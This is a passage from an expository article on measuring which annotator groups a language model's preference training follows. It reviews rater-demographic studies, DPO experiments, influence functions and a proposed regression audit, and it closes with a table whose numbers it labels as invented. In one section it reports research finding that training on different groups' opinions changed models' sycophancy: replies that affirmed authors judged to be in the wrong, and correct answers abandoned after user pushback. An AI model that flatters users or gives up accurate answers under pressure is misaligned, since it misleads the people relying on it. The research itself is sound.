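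If a group were no more or less like the model than others, about 25 percent of its members would be in the quarter of raters closest to the model. Lai and colleagues built the models' profiles from three of the datasets and compared them with raters from the fourth. Only 21 to 22 percent of men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa were in the closest quarter, compared with 28 to 29 percent of women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. These figures were almost identical for all four models. Lai and colleagues suggest the models share a bias from their pretraining text.

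A simpler explanation is that the measure hardly depends on the model. It compares only the direction of three-number profiles, not their size, so profiles built from quite different predictions could point almost the same way. The ranking of groups would then mostly reflect differences among the raters themselves. When the profiles came from the same dataset as the raters, the pattern was no longer stable. For one Llama model, 27 percent of the young men from Sub-Saharan Africa were in the closest quarter, and for another only 13 percent were. Lai and colleagues checked that the similarity scores weren't random, but that doesn't show that they reflect anything about a particular model.

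The method is also poorly suited to measuring which group's preferences a model follows. It builds the model's profile from items with ghost predictions, which match none of the raters' labels, so the model's predictions on those items don't match any group's chosen label.

### Whether the group is the right unit

People in the same group often disagree with each other as much as with everyone else. In Movva and colleagues' data, the standard deviation of individual raters' correlations with GPT-4 was 0.107 across the whole pool and ranged from 0.075 to 0.132 within the ten groups. If race and gender largely determined who agreed with GPT-4, the spread within groups should have been clearly lower.

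In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested how much a model can learn from group labels. They trained versions of Llama 3 8B to predict individual raters' scores on five tasks, including the POPQUORN and DICES ratings. One version was given only the text, one was also given the rater's age, gender, race and education, and another was given the text and a number identifying the rater. For new texts scored by raters from the training data, the demographic labels improved predictions somewhat and the identifying number improved them much more. Using both made no real difference compared with using the number alone.

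The demographic labels barely helped when the test used raters the model had never seen. Orlikowski and colleagues found the reason by dividing the raters it had seen according to how common their combinations of attributes were. The labels mainly helped with raters whose combination was unique, and brought no consistent improvement for raters with common combinations. If only one rater in the data is a Black woman in her early forties with a graduate degree, the model can use the labels to identify her and learn her habits without learning anything about Black women in general.

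An auditor could make the same mistake with a reward model that takes the rater's demographic attributes as input, concluding that it has learned what a group prefers when it has only memorized a few of the group's members. Testing the model on raters left out of the training data would reveal this. The result may not hold for every dataset, though. Orlikowski and colleagues discuss earlier work by Fleisig and colleagues in which predictions from the text improved when demographic labels were added and got worse when raters' ID numbers were added.

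Models are also unreliable substitutes for a group's missing raters. GPT-4 couldn't predict which conversations in DICES one racial group would find more unsafe than another group would. Occhipinti and colleagues told instruction-tuned models to rate comments as a member of a particular group would. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters' offensiveness scores were 0.052 above the overall average, but the instruction to answer as a Black person raised the models' scores by 0.080. Women's scores were only 0.003 above average, but the instruction to answer as a woman raised the models' scores by 0.039. The models' offensiveness scores were further from both groups' scores with these instructions than without them. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026) take the more sensible approach of spending a limited budget for human ratings on the groups whose judgments models predict worst (*Multi-Perspective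 LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*).

Group comparisons are still useful. Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether a group label predicts an individual's answer, while an audit is used to test whether a model tends to agree more with one group's average than another's. In the 55–45 example, the label is nearly useless for predicting an individual's vote, but the model's choice still determines which group's majority prevails. This matters to a company that serves both groups, even if each group is divided.

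Individual raters still matter for judging how certain a result is. POPQUORN has nearly 1,600 offensiveness ratings from Black raters, but since each person rated about 50 comments, the ratings come from only about 32 people. A few unusually strict raters could noticeably shift the group's average, and collecting more ratings from the same 32 people wouldn't fix that.

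## Training experiments that change whose ratings are used

A developer can test each group's influence directly by training the same model twice, once on one group's ratings and once on another's, and comparing the results. Researchers who study legislatures can't run an equivalent experiment because they can't repeat the same years with legislators who hear from only one group.

### What the comparison identifies

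A developer can show younger and older raters the same prompts and response pairs, then train one copy of a model on each group's choices with identical settings. Each model learns from only one group's choices, so coincidental agreement with the other group can't be mistaken for that group's influence. If the two models differ by more than two models trained on the same ratings would, the ratings caused the difference.

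This is the effect of a group's ratings within one pipeline. The effect might differ with another base model, as it did between the reward models built on Llama and Gemma. The comparison also shows what happens when a group supplies every rating, which isn't the same as its weight in a mixed pool. In the earlier 60/40 example, models trained separately on the two groups would favor opposite responses equally strongly, yet the pooled model gives the larger group's favorite response 96 percent of the time. A developer also can't assign people an age at random, so a difference between the "younger" and "older" models might come from the raters' politics.

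Such an experiment also can't show whose preferences an existing commercial chatbot follows. Training a small open model on Republicans' ratings might move it to the right, but that wouldn't show that a company had used any Republicans' ratings to train its chatbot.

### Models tuned on separate groups

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment of this kind with real ratings, published at the AAAI conference as *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated chatbot responses to five prompts, one response per prompt, on five dimensions, for a total of 27,375 ratings. All the prompts concerned gender. The responses came from a model without the usual safety training, so many were offensive.

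Ali and colleagues report the differences between the groups' ratings as changes in odds, which are easy to misread as changes in the ratings themselves. The last column of the table shows what each change in odds would mean if half of the comparison group agreed with the description.

| Description of the response | Group | Comparison group | Odds ratio | Share of the group agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
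| Toxic | Men | Women | 0.82 | 45% |
| Stereotypically biased | Men | Women | 0.79 | 44% |
| Emotionally aware | Conservatives | Liberals | 1.27 | 56% |
| Emotionally aware | Black raters | White raters | 1.44 | 59% |
| Sensitive | Conservatives | Liberals | 1.28 | 56% |
| Sensitive | Black raters | White raters | 1.58 | 61% |
| Helpful | Aged 51–60 | Aged 18–30 | 0.59 | 37% |

Ali and colleagues then used DPO to tune seven open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on the ratings of one group at a time. In each comparison, both groups supplied the same number of ratings. GPT-4o mini scored the tuned models' responses from 0 to 1.

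| Comparison | Outcome | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal ratings minus conservative ratings | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White ratings minus Black ratings | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Women's ratings minus men's ratings | Toxicity | −0.035 |

All three differences were statistically significant. For comparison, tuning on everyone's ratings of emotional awareness raised that score by 0.083, and tuning on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242. The political and racial differences are more than half as large as the full effect of training, and the gender difference is about a seventh as large. Each group's ratings affected only the dimension they were about. For example, the models tuned on women's toxicity ratings were as emotionally aware as those tuned on men's.

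These results are decent evidence that it mattered whose ratings the models learned from. They don't show that each model moved toward its own group, because GPT-4o mini judged the tuned models instead of members of either group. Its ratings of offensive text tend to match White raters' better than Black raters'. The models tuned on White raters' judgments might look more emotionally aware partly because GPT-4o mini judges emotional awareness in a similar way to those raters. Two human experts agreed with its scores about 85 percent of the time on 50 responses, but that doesn't show what Black or conservative raters would have thought. A better test would have had members of both groups rate the output of both models.

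Liberals' lower marks for emotional awareness cannot by themselves explain why the models differ, because DPO uses only which of two responses got the higher rating. If conservatives had simply added half a point to every response's rating, the training data would have been the same. Possible explanations include the groups ranking the responses differently or one group being more consistent.

Chance differences in which items each group rated are another possible explanation. Ali and colleagues drew each person's five items at random from a shared pool of 1,761, so the groups didn't rate the same set. The 138 Black participants supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness. With an equal number from White participants, only about a third of the items that one group rated would also appear in the other group's data. Random assignment keeps this from favoring either group on average,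 but the prompts and responses still differ between the groups. Repeating the experiment on seven base models doesn't average out this chance variation if all seven learned from the same ratings.

### Demographics compared with technical choices

Ali and colleagues also prepared the whole pool's toxicity ratings in different ways. The table shows how much each version lowered toxicity compared with the untuned models.

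| Preparation of the ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating, five-point scale | −0.242 |
| Every rating, three-point scale | −0.225 |
| Every rating, two-point scale | −0.198 |
| Average rating of each item | −0.229 |
| Most common rating of each item | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating of each item | −0.146 |
| Only items on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating lowered toxicity by 0.084 more than using only the majority rating, which is more than twice the difference between women's and men's ratings. The five-point scale lowered toxicity by 0.044 more than the two-point scale, slightly more than the gender difference. The training algorithm mattered even more. When the researchers trained for both dimensions at once, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159, while group relative policy optimization lowered it by 0.020.

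We can't make the same comparison for politics or race, because Ali and colleagues measured those effects on emotional awareness. The effects of changing the raters and improving the rating scale also aren't equivalent, because new raters can change what a model learns, while a better scale helps it learn more from the same raters.

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters carries a useful signal. The amount of data explains some of the pattern, because raters disagreed on about 85 percent of items, which left a tiny unanimous set. It can't explain everything, since averaging worked nearly as well as keeping every rating, even though it leaves one label per item, just as majority voting does. But averaging also cancels random errors, so it should beat majority voting even if the disagreement were pure noise. With about three raters per item and five possible ratings, there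 will often be no majority, and Ali and colleagues broke ties at random.

### Classifiers that didn't fit their own group

A model trained on a group's judgments doesn't necessarily predict that group best. In *Whose Preferences?*, a study of fairness in content moderation, Lerner, Dorner and colleagues (2024) showed 1,000 crowd workers pairs of comments and asked whether it would be unfair to delete one and keep the other. The comments in each pair were similar and often toxic, but mentioned different groups, such as Catholics and women. Lerner and colleagues chose the 1,500 pairs on which earlier raters had disagreed most, so the pairs divided raters in general but didn't necessarily divide any particular groups.

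Education made the clearest difference. Compared with people who had a bachelor's degree, people with only a high school education had 0.79 times the odds of accepting unequal treatment, and people who hadn't finished high school had 0.56 times the odds. Independents had 0.81 times the odds of Democrats. There were no significant differences between Republicans and Democrats, White and non-White workers, or men and women. Age had a significant effect, but the paper's table and text give opposite directions for it. According to the table, people aged 38 or over were more likely to want both comments treated alike.

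Lerner and colleagues then trained classifiers on one group's labels at a time. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages a classifier's accuracy on each of the two possible answers, so guessing scores 50 percent.

| Whose labels the classifier predicts | Trained on the same group | Trained on the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 62.0% | 62.7% |
| Men | 59.8% | 60.7% |
| Non-White workers | 55.6% | 58.4% |
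| White workers | 66.5% | 58.1% |
| Under 38 | 60.5% | 55.0% |
| 38 or over | 59.1% | 62.9% |

In four of the six rows, the classifier trained on the other group did better, but the differences for men and women are small. The classifiers for Democrats, independents and Republicans were within two points of each other whichever group's labels they predicted, and all three predicted independents' labels best. Lerner and colleagues had no education data for many of these workers, so they couldn't train classifiers by education, the attribute with the clearest gap.

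One reason for the odd pattern is that Lerner and colleagues, to get enough training data, used each worker's guess about what the average American would say as the label, rather than the worker's own opinion. All the groups were trying to describe the same thing, so the classifier trained on the better guesses could do best on every group. The number of workers may also matter, but it can't fully explain the pattern. The data included more White than non-White workers, which fits the results for race. But it also included about five times as many workers aged 38 or over as under 38, and the classifier trained on younger workers still did better on both age groups.

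The classifiers' accuracy on a test set that combined all the groups differed significantly by the gender, race and age of the workers who labeled the training data. Lerner and colleagues take this as evidence that differences in fairness preferences affect the trained models. However, accuracy could also differ if every group had the same idea of fairness but some gave noisier answers.

They also combined the group classifiers by majority vote. For 8 of 9 broad groups and 9 of 24 narrower ones, such as White Democratic women aged 38 or over, this did significantly better than a single classifier trained on everyone, and it was never significantly worse. Giving each group an equal vote might explain the gain, but combining several classifiers usually improves accuracy anyway, and White workers, already the best predicted racial group, gained more than non-White workers. Combining classifiers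 trained on random sets of workers would have separated the two explanations.

### Equal training, unequal gains

In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (August 2026), Zhao, Xiao and colleagues came closer to changing only whose judgments a model learns from. They had a language model turn each Pew survey question in OpinionQA into a casual message to a chatbot, with a reply arguing for each possible answer. For each group, they marked replies arguing for the group's most common answer as preferred and the others as rejected. Every group within an attribute had the same questions and the same number of training pairs, such as 28,170 each for Democrats and Republicans. They left out questions on which all the groups being compared had the same most common answer.

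The researchers trained four open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters each, for 13 groups. They measured how often each model's favored answer to a new question matched the group's most common answer. The table shows the DPO results, averaged over the four models.

| Group | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 40% | 53% | 13 |
| Republicans | 35% | 42% | 7 |
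| Women | 39% | 48% | 9 |
| Men | 41% | 44% | 3 |
| Never married | 40% | 49% | 9 |
| Married or living with a partner | 40% | 45% | 5 |

Every group gained, but the same amount of training helped some groups about two or three times as much as others. The differences by party and gender appeared in all four models, and the difference by marital status appeared in three. Differences by education and income were too small to distinguish from chance.

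The gains were also specific to the group. On questions where two groups had different favorite answers, a model chose a given group's answer 29 percent of the time before training. This rose to 41 percent after training on that group and fell slightly, to 28 percent, after training on another. Training therefore did not merely make the models better at picking generally popular answers.

Zhao and colleagues don't know why the gains were unequal. The models' starting point may matter, because Republicans' answers were further from it, and Bhatia and colleagues found that DPO strengthens positions a model already takes more easily than it creates new ones. The gender results don't fit this explanation, because the models began slightly closer to men but then moved much further toward women. Some groups may also agree more among themselves, which would make their favorite answers easier to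 predict. The researchers trained each model only once, so we can't tell how much the gains would vary between training runs.

Whatever the cause, a developer who gives two groups equal numbers of training examples can't assume the model will match them equally well. This experiment used survey answers and replies written by a model, though, so it may not predict what happens with people's ratings of real responses.

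### Changes outside the training topic

Zhao and colleagues found that training on different groups' opinions also changed the models' sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. In one test, the models replied to Reddit posts by people whom other readers had judged to be in the wrong in a personal dispute. On a five-point scale of how strongly a reply affirms the author, models trained on Democrats' answers scored 0.26 to 0.34 points higher than those trained on Republicans' answers. In another test, the researchers responded to each answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The Llama model trained on Republicans' answers replaced a correct answer with a wrong one on 25 percent of questions, compared with 19 percent for the one trained on Democrats' answers. The other three models showed smaller differences in the same direction.

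Models trained on Democrats' answers affirmed the authors more but were less ready to accept their version of events, so they weren't simply becoming more or less agreeable. Zhao and colleagues suggest that some of the change reflects moral views rather than flattery, since a model that has learned a group's opinions about work and family will judge a family dispute differently. An audit that uses only opinion questions would miss these changes.

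A small experiment with PRISM tested whether raters' opinions can carry over from neutral conversations to a model's answers to opinion questions. The experimenters took about 600 preference pairs from raters in each of four countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico), using only conversations in which nobody had asked the rater to discuss values or controversial subjects. They then trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on each country's pairs with DPO and compared each copy's answers to international survey questions with people's answers in all four countries.

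They found no reliable sign that national opinions carried over. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the American and British models were about 0.02 closer to their own country than to the average of the other three. The Chilean model was 0.03 further from its own country and the Mexican model 0.02 further, and all four differences could be due to chance. All four models were closer to American and British opinion than to Chilean and Mexican opinion, so this measure is weak evidence about the effect of training. Comparing different models on the same country is more informative, and the British model matched Chileans' answers slightly better than the Chilean model did.

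Writing style barely differed either. The American model used a few more colons and the British one a few more question marks, but a classifier trained to tell their responses apart was right only 52.7 percent of the time, compared with 51.7 percent for always guessing "American". The experiment suggests that any effect in this setting was small, but with such a small model and so few pairs, it is weak evidence that neutral ratings never transmit opinions.

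### Removing one group's ratings

Training a separate model for every group takes a lot of compute. A developer who has already trained a model on everyone's ratings can instead remove one group's ratings, retrain, and see what changes. This also shows how much that group matters in the pool the developer actually used, which is closer to what an auditor usually wants to know.

In the 60/40 example, removing the smaller group would raise the reward gap from 0.32 to 2.20 but hardly change the language model's outputs, since nearly all of them were already A. Removing the larger group would reverse the gap and switch nearly all the outputs to B. A developer should therefore record changes in the reward model as well as in the outputs. Otherwise, a group may seem to have no influence only because the outputs could hardly change further.

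Removing a group's ratings also differs from changing its judgments, which is how influence was defined at the start. Suppose 80 percent of each group prefers A. Removing either group leaves support at 80 percent, so neither seems to matter. But if the smaller group's support for A dropped to 20 percent, pooled support would fall to 56 percent. Removal shows how much a group's ratings change the model compared with training on the other raters alone, so it is informative only on items where the groups disagree.

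Removing ratings also leaves less training data, which can change a model no matter whose ratings were removed. The developer needs to compare the result with models retrained after removing the same number of raters at random, ideally repeating the random removal several times.

### Estimating the effect without retraining

Influence functions estimate what removal would do without any retraining. They measure how fast a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. With two responses, the estimate for removing a group is simple:

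change in reward gap ≈ g × (q − s) / (q × (1 − q))

Here g is the group's share of the raters, s is its support for A, and q is the support for A that the trained reward model predicts. The difference q − s measures how strongly the group's ratings push the model away from its current prediction. The denominator measures how strongly the ratings as a whole resist a change in the gap. For the smaller group, the formula gives 0.4 × (0.58 − 0.10) / (0.58 × 0.42), or about 0.79.

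The next table compares such estimates with exact retraining, for a pool of 100 raters of whom 58 prefer A.

| Ratings removed | Estimated reward gap | Reward gap after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| One rater who preferred B | 0.347 | 0.347 |
| The smaller group (40 raters) | 1.11 | 2.20 |
| The larger group (60 raters) | −0.47 | −2.20 |

The estimate is almost exact for one rater. For a whole group, it gets the direction of the change right but predicts less than half of its size, because it assumes a linear relationship when the actual one is curved. The formula therefore works best for small groups.

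In a real reward model, the denominator is a matrix with a row and a column for every trained parameter, which is far too large to compute directly. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, used an approximation that compresses the information about each comparison from 42 million numbers to about 65,000. For 100,000 comparisons, the compression took 11 hours, and calculating the influence scores then took about a minute and a half. A developer who has already compressed the comparisons should therefore be able to check another group quickly.

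Min and colleagues tested the method on biases they had planted, not on demographic groups. They took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public data on helpfulness and changed 6.6 percent of the labels to favor the longer response. They then collected a validation set of comparisons in which the better response was short, and calculated how much each training comparison hurt the reward model's performance on that set. A changed label got a worse score than an unchanged one about 80 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. For labels changed to favor flattering responses, the figure was 71 percent. In the unaltered data, human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 labels the method ranked most suspicious to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random.

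These tests show that influence scores can find comparisons that push a reward model in a particular direction, but not that the scores accurately measure the size of that push, which an auditor needs to compare two groups. Min and colleagues say the exact calculation that would reveal the error is infeasible for large language models, and that the error may grow with model size. When they reversed the labels of harmful comparisons and retrained, the reward model became more accurate on the validation sets. This confirms the direction of the estimates, but the test was fairly easy because the same validation sets had determined which labels to reverse.

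To use this method on annotator groups, an auditor could fill the validation set with contested items, count the older raters' choices as correct, and add up the scores of all the comparisons those raters made. The validation items would need to resemble the training data. Min and colleagues detected the planted biases with as few as 50 validation items, but detection fell from 80 percent to 62 percent when the items came from a different dataset.

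## How to estimate whom a model follows

A non-exhaustive search in December 2026 found no published study that applies Gilens's design to a language model by regressing the model's choices on two groups' support across many items. The closest it found is by Brown and colleagues, who use a rater's gender, race and education to predict whether a model gives the same label as that rater. Their regression measures agreement, so it can't show whether the model's labels change with a group's views. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) uses theories of political representation to compare prompting a model to mirror people's stated preferences with prompting it to reason about their broader interests. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports results for the examples that people disagreed about most. These resemble a divergence subset, but the paper selects them by disagreement among all raters, not between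 named groups.

The procedure below therefore combines lessons from research on legislatures with methods that studies of ratings have used separately. Nobody has yet tested it as a whole.

### The question and the items

An auditor should first write down the quantity to estimate. For the two age groups in the camera example, it could be how much more often the model takes a side when younger raters' support for taking a side is ten points higher, among items with the same support from older raters. The auditor should also fix the groups, the kind of prompt and the meaning of "yes" before seeing any results.

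The prompts should come from a source that doesn't depend on the model's answers, such as a random sample of users' questions on chosen topics. If an auditor instead collects prompts that led to complaints, and older users complain more, the sample will contain many cases in which older users didn't get what they wanted, whichever group the model usually follows.

Each prompt needs two responses that differ on the trait being audited, here one that takes a side and one that stays neutral. Two responses drawn from a chatbot often won't differ this way. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* tested 21 models on everyday prompts and found that, on average, only 15 percent of sets of four independently drawn responses included at least one that expressed traditional values. When the researchers asked a model to write four responses together "that represent diverse values", the figure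 rose to 60 percent. For values that emphasize economic and physical security, it rose from 30 to 53 percent.

Varied responses can also lower r, the correlation between the two groups' support. Lowering r from 0.9 to 0.6 raises 1 − r from 0.1 to 0.4, which improves the precision of the estimated difference between the groups' weights as much as collecting four times as many items. An auditor can use a small pilot to find topics on which the groups disagree, but should use different raters for the main study because the pilot raters may have disagreed about some items by chance. The final set should also include items on which the groups agree, since these help estimate the sum of their weights.

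### Equal numbers of fresh raters

The raters should be new people who give their own opinions, because those who helped train the model may have been following the company's instructions. Each group should supply the same number of ratings for every item, because unequal numbers can distort a joint regression, even one that includes every item.

Suppose a model gives two groups equal weights of 0.5, so that ten more points of support for a side from either group make the model five points more likely to take that side. Each group's true support averages 50 percent with a standard deviation of 25 points, and the correlation between the groups is 0.6. If 25 older raters and five younger ones judge each item, the regression estimates a weight of about 0.56 for the older group and about 0.29 for the younger. The younger group's measured support is noisier, so the regression relies more on the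 older group's to predict what the model does. With ten raters from each group, the estimated weights are equal but too low, at about 0.42 each.

This noise is easier to correct than the errors in Gilens's surveys, because much of it comes from sampling and its size can be calculated. If a share s of a group's n raters prefers a response, s × (1 − s) / (n − 1) estimates how much sampling adds to the variance of the group's support. In a linear regression, the auditor can remove the bias, on average, by subtracting the mean of these estimates from the measured variance. The correction doesn't cover errors that the groups share, so the auditor should still repeat some items with new wording.

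### Measuring the model before and after preference training

The comparison should be between the model just before preference training, not the base model, and the model just after it. Distance from a group's ratings is a poor measure of the change because tuning also makes models more confident. On a scale from 0 (all probability on one answer) to 1 (probability spread evenly), the base models that Occhipinti and colleagues tested averaged 0.92 and the tuned models 0.27. The researchers therefore also checked how often a model's most likely answer matched the group's most common one, which doesn't depend on confidence.

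One way to record a model's choice is to let each version answer every prompt freely, perhaps 20 times, and classify whether each answer takes a side. This is safer than comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the two prepared responses. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) found that, on most preference datasets, models often assigned a higher probability to the response people had rejected than to the one they had preferred, both before and after preference training.

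Another model can classify the responses, but its mistakes can distort the estimates. The GPT-4o classifier in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* was right 80 to 91 percent of the time on responses the researchers had labeled by hand. If a classifier with that accuracy makes mistakes equally often in both directions, a ten-point change in how often the fine-tuned model takes a side will appear as a change of 6 to 8 points. The ratio between two groups' weights is less affected, because the mistakes shrink both weights.

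### The main regression

The main analysis is a logistic regression on all the items:

log odds of taking a side after training = log odds before training + a + bY × younger support + bO × older support + c × length difference + k × quality difference + item effect

The slopes bY and bO are the results of interest. The item effect is a random effect that accounts for whatever else makes the model more or less likely to take a side on a particular prompt. Without it, the regression would treat 20 answers to the same question as 20 independent pieces of evidence.

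The regression fixes the coefficient on the starting model's log odds at 1 because, in the standard theory, training adds the reward gap divided by the penalty weight to those log odds. If the coefficient were estimated, random variation in the starting model's answers would tend to pull it below 1, and some of the starting model's lean toward a group would then look like an effect of training. If the starting model never takes a given side on a prompt, its log odds for that side are minus infinity. Adding half an answer to each count avoids this.

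The same theory suggests that a smaller penalty weight makes both slopes steeper, so their ratio is a better guide to the groups' relative weights than their steepness. If training counted every rater equally and the original pool was 40 percent younger and 60 percent older, the ratio of the younger group's slope to the older group's should be roughly 2 to 3. A steeper slope for older raters would then reflect only their larger share of the pool.

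Controlling for length and quality can distort the estimate, but so can omitting them. If younger raters prefer short answers and the model has learned to give them, holding length constant removes from the estimate part of what the model learned from those raters. If the longer response is usually the one that takes a side, omitting length could make a preference for long answers look like a preference for taking sides. It is best to write pairs of similar length and quality. Otherwise, the auditor should report the slopes with and without these controls. The auditor should also control for topic if the model takes sides much more often on some subjects than on others.

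Raters need random effects too, but in a second equation, because the outcome in the first is the model's choice:

log odds that a rater prefers taking a side = the group's level for this item + the rater's own tendency

The main regression uses the group's level, converted into a percentage, as the measure of support. The term for each rater's own tendency keeps a few people who always favor neutral answers from determining their group's level. Fitting both equations together carries the uncertainty about support into the slopes, so it replaces the simpler correction for sampling noise. Such models are common in studies of raters. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) describes a logistic regression of people's labels with random effects for texts and annotators. Homan, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Intersectionality in AI Safety*,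 fitted multilevel models to 101,286 ratings of chatbot conversations and found combined effects of race and gender, particularly among South Asian and East Asian women. An audit that compared only men with women could miss these effects.

The slopes measure responsiveness, not influence. Gelman describes a similar problem in American politics, where the political differences between red and blue states track the views of upper-income voters more closely than those of lower-income voters. Officials' positions may therefore be easier to predict from the views of the rich, even if officials don't listen to the rich in particular. A company's guidelines could likewise resemble the views of older raters without those raters having influenced them. Only an experiment that changes the ratings can rule this out, such as the one in which Ali and colleagues tuned models on one group at a time.

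### What a divergence subset can add

Enns advises researchers not to limit data to items on which groups differ, and says that those who do must show that Simpson's paradox isn't affecting their results. An audit can still use this subset for description. If the groups' majorities oppose each other on 400 items, readers will want to know how often each side won, and a win share is much easier to understand than a slope in log odds. The auditor should report the win share next to the share each group would win if the model took sides just as often but on random items, because that benchmark is often not 50 percent.

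A win share can't show that a group has no influence on a model. For example, a model might always give the response with more support in a pool of 60 older and 40 younger raters. If 70 percent of each group backs its own side, the older group wins every time. But if only 55 percent of older raters favor taking a side while 70 percent of younger raters oppose it, the model will stay neutral, because only 45 of the 100 raters want it to take a side. A sample containing only items of the first type would give the younger group a win share of zero, even though its preferences affect the model's responses.

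### How many items an audit needs

Suppose an auditor wants to tell a win share of 55 percent from 50 percent. With n opposed items, the 95 percent margin of error is about 1.96 × √(0.25 / n). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives n = 385. If the groups' majorities oppose each other on one item in five, the auditor needs about 1,900 items in total.

Even with that many items, the auditor has only about a 50 percent chance of detecting the difference, because half of all samples from a model with a true win share of 55 percent will show a smaller share. To have an 80 percent chance, the auditor needs about 780 opposed items, or 3,900 items in total.

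These figures are for an auditor who knows what each group's majority prefers. With few raters, many items on which the groups agree will appear opposed, and these pull the measured win share toward 50 percent. The table shows how many items it takes for the margin of error to equal the gap from 50 percent, assuming that both groups are divided to the same degree on every item and that one item in five is truly opposed.

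| How each group splits | Raters per group | Items that appear opposed | Measured win share | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majorities known exactly | – | 20% | 55.0% | 1,900 |
| 80–20 | 11 | 21% | 54.6% | 2,200 |
| 60–40 | 25 | 36% | 51.9% | 7,100 |
| 60–40 | 11 | 42% | 51.2% | 15,800 |

With 60–40 splits, the audit would take about 350,000 ratings with either number of raters, more than the 233,319 comparisons in the dataset from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. Real items probably fall between 60–40 and 80–20 splits. If each response is equally likely to be the favorite, votes that always split 60–40 would score about 0.04 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and 80–20 votes would score about 0.36. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, measured agreement of 0.28 in MultiPref and below 0.2 in most of the other preference datasets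 they tested.

The joint regression uses the same data better than the win share does, because it includes how strongly each group leans and the items on which the groups agree. If support varies as in the earlier example with equal weights, a rough calculation that ignores rater noise suggests that the regression needs fewer than half as many items to detect the same difference.

### The recovery check

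Because nobody knows how much weight a real model gives each annotator group, an auditor can only check the regression's accuracy on simulated models whose weights are known. Enns's simulations showed that several standard methods fail this kind of test on Gilens's data.

To check the method, the auditor first fits the rater equation to the real ratings to estimate each group's support on every item, and treats those estimates as the truth. The auditor then chooses a weight for each group and simulates a model's choices from the true support and those weights. Next, the auditor simulates new votes from the same number of raters as in the real study, runs the whole analysis on the simulated votes and choices, and repeats the process about 1,000 times. The simulated choices must be based on the true support, not the measured percentages, because otherwise the check would leave out rater noise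 and make the method look better than it is.

The auditor should try at least four cases: equal weights, a weight of zero for each group in turn, and zero for both. The cases with a single zero are the hardest. The table shows the weights that a joint regression without noise correction would return on average if the model followed one group completely (weight 1) and ignored the other (weight 0). It uses the same assumptions about support as before.

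| Raters from the followed group | Raters from the ignored group | Estimated weight of the followed group | Estimated weight of the ignored group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| 25 | 25 | 0.85 | 0.08 |
| 25 | 5 | 0.87 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.53 | 0.25 |

In every row, the regression gives the ignored group some weight. This happens because the followed group's support is measured with noise, and the ignored group's measured support helps predict the followed group's true support. In the last row, the ignored group gets almost half as much weight as the followed group. More items would only make these wrong estimates more precise, so the auditor needs more raters per item or a correction for noise.

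A method passes if its average estimates are close to the true weights and its 95 percent intervals contain them about 95 percent of the time. When a group's true weight is zero, the method should produce a significant weight in only about 5 percent of the simulations. If the method fails, the auditor can still publish the agreement rates and win shares, but shouldn't claim to know the weights.

Omar and colleagues simulated a test of whether a model can replace a human rater. The test takes three people's ratings of each item, replaces one with the model's, and checks whether agreement falls by more than a small margin. They simulated two groups of raters with different views, one larger than the other. A model that followed the larger group usually passed, but one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated the pool. If a model should represent both groups,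 they suggest running the test within each, which takes at least three ratings per item from each group. But when the groups often agree, a model that follows only one of them could pass in both, so the test can't replace the joint regression. They also found that a model answering at random began to pass once agreement among people fell below 0.1, which is a good reason to include the case where neither group has any weight.

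The recovery check covers only the explanations that the auditor thinks to simulate. If a developer's guidelines drive the real model's choices, a regression that passed all four tests could still give weight to whichever group's preferences the guidelines resemble. The auditor can add a simulated model that follows such guidelines to see how large this false weight could be.

### Reading a set of results

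The numbers in the next table are invented. They describe an audit of 2,000 items, each rated by 25 people from each age group. The age groups' majorities disagree on 400 of the items. Brackets show 95 percent intervals.

| | Raters under 35 | Raters over 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority before training | 58% | 58% |
| Agreement with the majority after training | 69% | 71% |
| Win share after training | 43% | 57% |
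| Win share expected by chance | 47% | 53% |
| Slope before training | 0.9 (0.3 to 1.5) | 0.8 (0.2 to 1.4) |
| Slope after training, given the starting model | 1.2 (0.6 to 1.8) | 3.0 (2.4 to 3.6) |
| Recovery check: true slopes 2 and 2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Recovery check: true slopes 0 and 3 | 0.1 | 2.9 |
| Recovery check: true slopes 3 and 0 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| Recovery check: true slopes 0 and 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

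Training raised the model's agreement rates with both groups by similar amounts. Most of the increase comes from the 1,600 items on which the groups' majorities agree, so it is weak evidence of which group the model follows.

The younger group won 172 of the 400 opposed items, or 43 percent, with a margin of error of about five points. That is clearly below 50 percent, but the trained model took a side on only 140 of these items, while younger raters wanted it to on 240. If it had taken sides on 140 items at random, the younger group would have won about 188, or 47 percent. The observed share is within the margin of error of that figure, so it can't show by itself whether the model favors either group.

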